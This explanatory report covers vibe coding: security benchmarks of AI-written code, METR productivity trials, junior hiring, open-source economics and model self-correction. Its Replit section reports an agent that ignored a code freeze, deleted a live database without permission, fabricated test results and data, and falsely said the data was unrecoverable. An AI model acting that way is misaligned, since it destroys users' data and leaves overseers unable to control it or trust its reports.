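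Sustained help can make people more independent. *LearnAI* (2026) describes a university tutoring programme in which one participant was an education student who had no coding background and had felt overwhelmed by code. After more than ten sessions, she was combining several tools on her own to prepare material for a conference talk. She too is a single case, and she had a lot of teaching.

### Changing a program later

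In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone has to change a program that an agent wrote. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where each player places two symbols per turn. They randomly assigned one group to use an agent that edited the code directly, as in vibe coding. The other group had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

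The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. In that group, students who had done poorly on a web programming quiz produced first versions as good as those of students who had done well. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that AI helps less skilled people finish a program.

The students then answered questions about their own code, and the agent group did much worse. Within that group, weaker programmers made games as good as those of stronger programmers but understood their code less. Students who pasted in the task text and accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less.

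Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to extend the game without the agent, by adding a reset button, coloured symbols and a new way to win. The agent group had started from better code but found it harder to work with, and their lead nearly disappeared. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how complete each student's first version had been, the agent users did worse than the others.

The participants were computer science students with an average of five years of coding experience, so beginners would presumably have struggled more. But a vibe coder would normally still have the agent. The extension task more closely resembles a situation where the agent is unavailable or can't fix a fault, which is when the non-developers in the survey reported giving up.

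Keeping the agent does not make later changes safe either. In *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four apps, then add a feature, restructure the app and modify a feature. The researchers found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and for every tool. They did so by comparing each version with a list of expectations written beforehand, which few hobbyists would have. Because the prompts followed a fixed script, the experiment doesn't show how many failures a persistent beginner could have got the model to repair.

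None of these studies followed a non-programmer's app through months of use. Research on non-programmers is limited in general. Of the sources that Siddeeq and colleagues examined for differences between audiences, 78% are aimed at novices or non-programmers, but the review could not report how novices and experts differ. For code written by autonomous agents in general, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that human developers did about 83% of the later maintenance and agents 17%. People changed the agent-written files less often than human-written ones, which could mean that the code was stable, that few people used it, or that it was hard to understand.

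## The Replit database deletion and the exposed Lovable apps

In July 2025 an agent on Replit deleted a live database while its owner was publicly trying out the tool. A few months earlier, a developer had found that many apps built with Lovable let outsiders read their users' data. The apps had seemed to work in both cases.

### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he began blogging about Replit on 12 July. An account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, says that over nine days he had Replit's agent build a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database were on Replit.

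Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he posted that it kept ignoring these freezes. He wrote that he had spent a good day rewriting the app's main pages with the agent before it deleted the production database, which held the real data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

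The "code and action freeze", which Fortune describes as a protective measure, protected the data only as long as the agent followed it, because the agent evidently could still delete the database.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation. SFist (2025) quotes screenshots in which it wrote that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a "catastrophic failure of judgment". These phrases are poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model could plausibly give an angry user a remorseful confession whatever led to the deletion.

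Some of the agent's other messages were false. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists fabricated test results and fake data. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, and he seems to have believed it, but Replit did recover it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also undoes database changes.

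Replit's chief executive apologised. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists two fixes, safer rollbacks and separate databases. With separate databases, an agent can work on a development copy, where a mistake doesn't affect the real records. Unlike a freeze, this protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user doesn't notice.

### The rule missing from Lovable apps

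Apps built with Lovable run mostly in the visitor's browser, which requests data from an outside database service. Any visitor's browser can therefore reach the database, which is normal for this type of app. To keep the data private, each table needs a rule stating who may read or change which rows. Programmers call this row-level security. In the running club's app, the rule might let a member see only the row with her own name and address.

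On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer and others discovered that many Lovable apps had no such rule or had one that didn't fit the app. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, explains that outsiders could read sensitive data and insert their own data. The database never checked who was making a request. If the club's app had this fault, its pages would still show Ana only her own details, but the database would send everyone's details to a stranger who requested them.

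Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) counts more than 170 exposed apps. Superblocks sells a competing product, which the post recommends as the better choice. Plushcap's summary of the post adds that the fault affected 303 endpoints, the addresses at which an app requests data. The exposed data included email addresses, phone numbers and API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach paid services.

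The fault is listed in the CVE, a public catalogue of security flaws. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It also notes that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. That may be true under the contract, but Lovable sells to people who cannot program, and a customer who has never heard of row-level security can't be expected to notice that it is missing.

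Lovable also added a security scan. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that the default settings of such tools have improved, but that wrong or incomplete access rules are still the most common fault in the AI-built apps Pluto scans. Pluto sells security services, so it has a reason to find problems, but its explanation is plausible. It says developers often misapply or override the rules even when the tool switches them on. A scanner can easily detect whether a rule exists, but checking whether the rule is right requires knowing whom the owner wants to let in.

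### What a working app doesn't reveal

A missing permission check, like the readable passwords behind the running club's sign-up page, doesn't show when someone clicks through the app. The owner logs in as herself, sees her own data and has no reason to try anything else. A missing backup also doesn't show until the data is gone.

A backup existed, but Lemkin was relying on the agent to tell him so. Fake records and invented test results also make a broken app look healthy, so they could have misled him even if he had watched closely how the app behaved. He needed a source of information that the agent did not control, such as Replit's documentation or support staff.

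### How often working code is insecure

Neither incident shows how common such faults are. Researchers measure that by giving coding agents tasks with a known security trap and scoring separately whether the code works and whether it is secure.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of this kind, SusVibes, from human programmers' mistakes. They searched more than 20,000 security fixes in open-source projects for features that somebody had first written insecurely. For each of the 186 features they kept, they went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature's code and had a model write a request for it that didn't mention security. The agent being tested receives the request and the rest of the project, which averages 236,000 lines.

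Two sets of hidden tests then check the result, one for whether the feature works and the other for the original security flaw. To validate the tests, Zhao and colleagues required the old insecure code to pass the first set and fail the second, and the repaired code to pass both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that would have rejected a safe solution just because it differed from the project's own.

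SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent that solved the most tasks, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks (about 106), but that code was also secure for only 11.8% of the tasks (about 22). Roughly four out of five working solutions contained the flaw.

One of those flaws was in the password check of Django, a toolkit for building websites. When an account has no usable password, Django's own code still runs a dummy check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned an answer immediately. Logins still worked, so hardly anyone would notice the flaw by using the site, but the difference in timing could reveal which usernames exist.

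Models have since become better at producing working code, but the gap remains. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 450 tasks in seven programming languages. The tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities, each used at three sizes: filling in a function, writing a whole file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The security tests attack the running program and check the result. Wu and colleagues also pasted the correct fix into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how it runs, and discarded any task where the code then passed the security tests.

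Claude Fable 5 produced working code for 91.1% of the tasks and working, secure code for 25.1%, the best result of the six. GPT-5.6 Sol came close, with 89.1% and 24.7%. Kimi K3 had the most working code, at 91.3%, but only 16.4% of its solutions were also secure. The results depended heavily on the type of weakness. These are averages over the six models:

| Type of weakness | Working | Working and secure |
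|---|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Injection, where the program runs a user's input as a command | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Access control, where people can do things they have no right to do | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Information exposure, where the program returns private data | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The Lovable fault belongs with the last two types. For information exposure, only one attempt in 144 both worked and was secure. Wu and colleagues argue convincingly that models, like good programmers, often guard against memory errors as part of writing a loop properly, but that which data an app should withhold is a policy the request doesn't include.

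For example, Kimi K3 had to write a feature that imports settings from an uploaded file. It wrote 33 checks of its own and caught a bug involving damaged files. But none of the checks used a malicious file, and the finished feature would have run commands hidden in one. Wu and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training agents to pass tests.

In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model that writes less secure code. On tasks where both wrote working code, Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden risk. They then trained Qwen on examples of secure code and of security planning and testing. On 78 SusVibes tasks with types of weakness absent from the training data, the share of its solutions that were both working and secure rose from 7.7% to as much as 19.2%.

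The most recent measurements come from *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review that also tested thirteen current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Every leading model wrote working but insecure code on roughly four in ten SusVibes tasks. Stronger models wrote more secure code overall, but progress can be slow. When Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own SusVibes leaderboard, tested three successive OpenAI models in the same coding agent, working solutions rose from 63.1% to 70.9%, while secure ones rose only from 21.8% to 23.5%.

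These percentages don't measure how much of all AI-written code is secure. Every task contains a trap, which many ordinary programs do not, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult tasks. On BaxBench, an older benchmark in which models build the server side of an app from scratch, the closed models that Kadam tested produced working code that withstood the attacks in 56% to 59% of cases. The tests look only for known flaws, though, so a solution that passes could have others.

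### Human mistakes and automatic checks

Defenders of AI-written code reply that people write insecure code too. SusVibes is good evidence of this, since every task in it uses a feature that a human programmer first wrote insecurely. By design, the original human code would score 100% for function and 0% for security. The benchmark therefore can't show that agents are worse than people, and on these features the agents' code was somewhat more secure than the first human attempt.

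Few studies directly compare the security of AI-written and human-written code, and most of them are old. Kadam describes one in which researchers gave GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, situations where human developers had introduced a flaw. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than it wrote the fixed version, but not every time. In another study, people who had an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence about whether Fable 5 writes safer code than a typical programmer.

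The overconfidence may matter more than the comparison, because it affects whether anyone looks for the flaws. Zhao and colleagues knew about the human mistakes in SusVibes because programmers had found and repaired them, but perhaps no one will ever read the code of a vibe-coded app.

The simplest safeguard is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, which any user could add, asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working, secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved, however, and scores on information exposure stayed near the bottom for every model they retested. Hints had helped less in 2025, when Zhao and colleagues told their agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid and its secure share rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

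Tools can also check the code automatically, as Lovable's scan does. Many use a static analyser, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. The tool can then pass the warnings back to the model and have it try again. Kadam compared 29 techniques for making AI-written code more secure, including several of this type, using one model, Gemma 4 31B. Each was measured against a simple alternative in which the model writes about four versions and an analyser helps to pick the best. Compared with this alternative, 23 techniques produced fewer warnings, but only six produced a larger share of code that was both working and secure. Most of those differences are small enough to be chance. It is evidently easier to reduce a scanner's warnings than to write secure code, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that an app is secure.

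A second model might catch more flaws. In Wu and colleagues' results, at least one of the six models solved 44% of the tasks securely, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. This suggests that different models avoid different flaws, which is a point in favour of automated code review of the kind Anthropic uses. But a real reviewer would have to recognise the secure version without seeing the hidden tests, and for the other 56% of the tasks, none of the six models wrote one.

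## Experienced developers, junior jobs and open-source projects

Professional programmers can catch many of the faults that vibe coders miss, because they can read the code. But reading code, writing prompts and waiting for answers all take time, so AI doesn't necessarily make a good programmer faster. Developers' own impressions of whether it does are unreliable.

### The METR trial of early 2025

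METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known test, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new work. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

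Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, so a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%, which would have shortened the hour-long job to 48 minutes. Outside experts' predictions were further off, with economists expecting a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

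If the developers had chosen when to use AI, they would probably have used it for routine tasks and done the awkward ones by hand. The AI tasks would then have looked quick even if AI had saved no time. Random assignment prevents this because it doesn't depend on the task. But with 246 tasks, the two groups weren't perfectly balanced. The developers' estimates suggest the AI tasks were slightly harder, and the raw difference in time was 34%. Adjusting for those estimates gives the 19% figure.

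Listing the tasks in advance also avoids the need to measure work by lines of code or proposed changes, as several earlier studies did. AI can increase both without getting more work done. In this trial, developers with AI produced 47% more lines for each hour of work they had forecast. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain, even though the tasks took longer with AI.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found support for five: unreliable output, the size of the projects, the developers' familiarity with them, unwritten conventions that the model had no information about, and over-optimism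 about AI. The slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well.

The developers could predict reasonably well which tasks would be long, as their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about .6. They specifically misjudged how AI affected the time they took. Some said that AI made the work less tiring, which might make an hour feel shorter, but the trial didn't establish this.

The result applies to experts working on large, mature programs they know well, with the tools of early 2025. It doesn't cover beginners. It also doesn't cover small new projects or unfamiliar code, where Becker and colleagues say AI may save a lot of time. In an older experiment they describe, developers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster. Training data contains many such servers, and writing one doesn't require years of experience with a particular project.

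### The follow-up that developers avoided

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than before. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
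| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR's post calls the second result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. AlgeriaTech's *The Measurement Problem That Enterprises Are Finally Confronting* reports both this and the 4% result as slowdowns, and concludes that the later experiment, like the first, found that AI slowed developers down. Both later estimates were in fact speedups, but their intervals include zero, so even taken at face value they don't rule out that AI made no difference.

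METR doesn't take these results at face value. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to do half of their work without AI, so the experiment lost the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

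An experiment can miss a large effect if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the first eight to the experiment, the measured saving is zero.

Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, and that AI was speeding these developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

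*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the tasks that developers did submit, estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a great deal. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, and the tasks they did not submit probably had above-average savings. But a 12% speedup is much smaller than a reduction from 20 hours to two.

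### What surveys and project records add

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and many academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more value they produced with AI, respondents gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. The two measures differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

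For comparison, cutting task time by 18% means working about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covers newer tools and a different group of people, so some of the difference may be real. But there are also good reasons to think the answers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and judged that both were exaggerating. AI companies' published staff surveys also depend on people estimating what they would have done without AI.

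Project records avoid this problem, but they count output, which the first trial was designed not to rely on. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. It used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work on a small but growing share of days. This is hard to explain unless AI made some people much more productive, but the result depends on the models' estimates, and engineers who build a coding agent are unusually well placed to use one.

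Other data suggest that much of the extra code is held up before release. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites figures from CircleCI, a company that automatically builds and tests code for thousands of teams. Test runs rose by 59%, but the median team's runs on the main branch, the version of a program that it ships from, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. A few heavy users of agents could account for most of the 59% rise, in which case the typical team may have changed little.

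### Junior programming jobs

If AI does save experts time, employers may need fewer beginners. The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses US payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. The study follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly take over, and divides them into five groups. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists computer programmer, web developer and proofreader among the most exposed jobs, and power-line installer and bus mechanic among the least exposed.

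Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed groups (89 rather than 110 for every 100 young people employed at the start). In data up to July 2025, this gap was 15%.

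Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they laid them off faster. Base pay hardly differed between exposed and other jobs.

Software developers follow the same pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month, shows large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Sivan, summarising the study's first version, reports a 20% fall for the youngest group between October 2022 and July 2025.

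Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces textbook knowledge than knowledge people pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. This explanation fits the METR trial, in which one thing the AI lacked was unwritten knowledge of a project.

But AI wasn't the only thing affecting young workers in these years. Remote work had become common during the pandemic, interest rates had started rising in March 2022, and students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted were starting to look for jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, while adjusting for other differences between them:

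| Adjusted for | Employment growth at ages 22–25, most exposed against least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points lower |
| Share of remote or hybrid job adverts | 15.2 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points lower |
| All three | 8.0 points lower (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains a little, and education explains about half. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure, adjusted for education, is the better one. Or AI may hurt graduates' jobs because those jobs depend on textbook knowledge, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

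The researchers also left out computer occupations and technology firms, and the gap barely changed. This rules out a slump in technology hiring as the main reason exposed jobs in general fell behind. But the check excludes most young programmers, so it does not explain what happened to them. The end of the pandemic hiring boom and a 2022 tax change that stopped US firms from deducting the cost of software development all at once are still plausible causes.

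The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. According to ADP Research, the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. The best model on SWE-bench in 2023 solved about 2% of the benchmark's tasks, so AI is unlikely to have been doing many programmers' work by then. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that, after adjusting for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that other factors caused at least some of the earlier fall.

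The payroll sample contains too many large firms to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, where the margin of error included zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. Much software work falls in those sectors, so the payroll figures are probably more reliable for programmers than for young workers in general.

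Other researchers disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reviews several studies. One found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but it was no stronger at firms that encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Fortune (2026) mentions an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that points to a broader decline in job openings, which would hurt first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs.

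AI has probably reduced hiring of junior programmers since 2024. The evidence is that the gap kept widening as the models improved and long after interest rates had peaked. Nobody has separated AI's share of the decline from that of other causes.

### Open-source projects

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change for free. Nearly all modern programs depend on it, and vibe coding tools install ready-made open-source packages without telling the user. A project's maintainers, the people who look after it, are often volunteers. Some earn money indirectly, when people who read the project's documentation then buy a paid product, hire the maintainer or offer them a job.

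Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what happens when AI agents use the packages and people no longer visit the projects. In the model, a developer first pays to build a package and then finds out how good it is. She shares it if the expected reward covers the cost of documenting and maintaining it. The reward depends on how many people use the package directly. If *v* is the share of use that goes through AI, then

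reward per user = original reward × (1 − *v*)

AI also helps developers by lowering the cost of building new packages from existing ones. In a case that Koren and colleagues work through, 70% of use goes through AI and the cost of building a package falls by about 12%. That saving would keep as many developers as before if the reward per user fell by about 11%, but the reward falls by 70%.

The number of shared packages also drops by 70%. AI makes each remaining package about 1.5 times as useful, but users have fewer to choose from and less often find one that fits. Putting the paper's preferred values into its formula for users' overall benefit gives a fall of about 36%. Each person gains by switching to AI, but the switch removes the reason to share packages, which leaves everyone worse off.

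The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. If only developers use AI and everyone else still visits the projects, the model predicts more developers and better packages, with no fall in the number shared. The paper cites a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through the work of employees, who are paid whether or not anyone reads the documentation. But for such income to be enough when AI users bring in nothing, about 84% of a project's income would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use it.

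The predicted fall in the number of shared packages depends just as much on the model's assumption that AI makes packages cheaper to build but not cheaper to maintain. If maintenance also became 70% cheaper, the number would not fall at all in the model. Coding agents might eventually cut maintenance costs by about that much, but AI can also add to maintenance work.

Tailwind CSS is a popular toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator, quoted by Koren and colleagues, says that visits to its documentation have fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue is down close to 80%, although more people use the toolkit than ever. The model predicts this for a project that sells to its visitors, but one company's account can't show how common the problem is.

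The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, says 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop". These reports described weaknesses that didn't exist, and volunteers spent hours checking them. Anyone can produce such a report in a minute, but a maintainer can't safely ignore any report because it may be genuine.

Honest contributions can create work too. In preliminary tests on some of the projects in METR's first trial, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. Somebody has to fix these problems before the project can accept the change. Newer models probably leave less undone. Many of the developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second experiment contribute to open source themselves, so they evidently find AI useful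 when they direct it. Projects have trouble when strangers submit AI output they haven't checked.

Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies share subscription income with the projects their agents use, much as Spotify pays musicians, to keep those projects going. The agents already record which packages they install. In the model, an AI user would have to bring in at least 84% as much money as a direct user does now, which would be hard to achieve.

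### More software, but few more downloads

People are publishing far more software than they did two years ago. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports, using data from the research firm Sensor Tower, that the number of new apps per year on Apple's App Store fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of new apps was 84% higher than a year earlier. By the end of June, the year's total had reached almost 560,000, according to TechSpot (2026).

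Appfigures, a second firm, counts somewhat differently but finds the same upturn. Its report *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives 557,000 new apps for 2025, up 24%. Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) cites Appfigures data showing that new apps rose 80% on the App Store in the first quarter of 2026, and 60% when Google's store is included.

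TechSpot reports that App Store downloads rose by only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026. It attributes most of the new apps to people with little or no coding experience. That may be right, but a count of new apps doesn't show who made them, and professionals also publish faster with AI.

Most software found few users even before vibe coding. Of roughly 125 million projects on GitHub, Koren and colleagues count only about 10 million that have ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". The new apps may be no worse on average than the old ones and still go unnoticed, because many more apps now compete for almost the same number of downloads. Store figures also leave out programs that people make only for themselves, such as Scheinfeldt's swimming log, which can still be worth making.

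## Models that revise their own answers and train on them: Self-Refine, Absolute Zero and SEAL

A language model can also revise a single answer it has written or, in a larger loop, train on problems, solutions or notes it wrote itself. Both approaches need some way to tell better outputs from worse ones.

### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism, with a separate prompt for each step. It repeats the criticism and rewriting up to four times, stopping early if it finds nothing to fix. In one example, the model was asked to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. Its first program added them one at a time. The model then criticised this as slow and recommended the formula N(N+1)/2, which it used in its second program.

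Across seven tasks and three models, revision raised scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-4's score for writing sentences containing 20 to 30 given words rose from 15% to 45%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The largest reported gain, from 25.4% to 74.6%, was in chat replies. Those figures are how often GPT-4 preferred its own drafts and how often it preferred its revisions when it compared the two, so revisions no better than the drafts would have scored about 50%.

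In maths, revision added 0.2 points at most. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its answers was "everything looks good", so it rarely pointed to anything to fix. When an outside source identified the wrong answers for the model, the gain rose to more than five points.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their reasoning without such help. The tests used school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In one version, the model decided whether to change its answer. In the other, a program with the correct answers stopped the revision as soon as the model was right.

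| Model and task | First answer | After two revisions, unaided | With correct answers as a stop signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per task, so its drop in maths amounts to 13 questions. But unaided revision also lowered the scores of the other two models tested, with every wording the researchers tried. The last column overstates the benefit of revision, because the stop signal prevents models from changing right answers and, on multiple-choice questions, lets them rule out a wrong option and pick another.

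Huang and colleagues also found that part of the original gain came from a weak first prompt. Revising had raised ChatGPT's score on the word-list task from 44% to 67%. When the first prompt spelled out the requirement, ChatGPT scored 81.8% before revising and 75.1% after.

### When a second look helps

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, so its effect on accuracy is

change = (share wrong × chance of repair) − (share right × chance of spoiling)

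Revision can lower a strong model's score because most of its answers are already right. GPT-4 got 4.5% of the maths problems wrong, so correcting every mistake would raise its score by 4.5 points. Changing just one in 20 of its right answers to a wrong one would lower its score by about 4.8 points.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected its own answers to competition maths problems. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first try to 41.4% on the second. It corrected about one in ten of its wrong answers, but changed three in ten of its right answers to wrong ones.

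Revision therefore helps when checking is easier than writing, or when the checker has information the writer didn't. In the word-list task, fitting 30 words into one sentence is hard, but finding the missing ones only takes a comparison with the list. A coding agent that runs its program and reads the error message gains information it didn't have when it wrote the code. Neither condition holds for a maths problem with no answer key, because to find a subtle slip, the model must do much the same reasoning that produced it.

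Models can often repair an error when told it is there. *FoE* (2026) inserted a message saying that the model's reasoning contained a mistake. When the message came before the model had finished its first solution, the model made a genuine correction 67.1% of the time. In most of the other cases, it changed the wording but kept the same faulty logic.

Newer studies fit this account. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an analysis in which unaided revision still helped somewhat with explicit requirements that a model can check one by one. In another study it reviews, nine models revised their own literary translations. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

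### Training a model to correct itself

Kumar and colleagues first tried training the model on cases where it had successfully corrected itself. This made its second attempts even worse, because it still couldn't tell when to leave an answer alone. When they added examples of correct answers left unchanged, the model learned to change almost nothing.

They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can do well by improving its first try and repeating it as the second. The researchers prevented this by training in two stages. First they rewarded good second tries while keeping the first tries close to the original model's. Then they trained both tries together, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

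In one problem, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its first try, it multiplied the numbers to get 192 but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and got 24 and then the correct answer, 3. Over the whole test, the untrained model scored 11.2 points lower on its second try than on its first, while the trained model scored about 4.4 points higher, an improvement of 15.6 points.

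After training, the model corrects itself without outside help, but its weights contain outside information from training, when a program compared every answer with the known correct answer.

Training on automatically checkable tasks soon became the standard way to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model attempts a problem with a known answer, a program checks the model's answer against it, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to correct answers. Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. The method suits maths and programming best, because a program can check a number or run a test.

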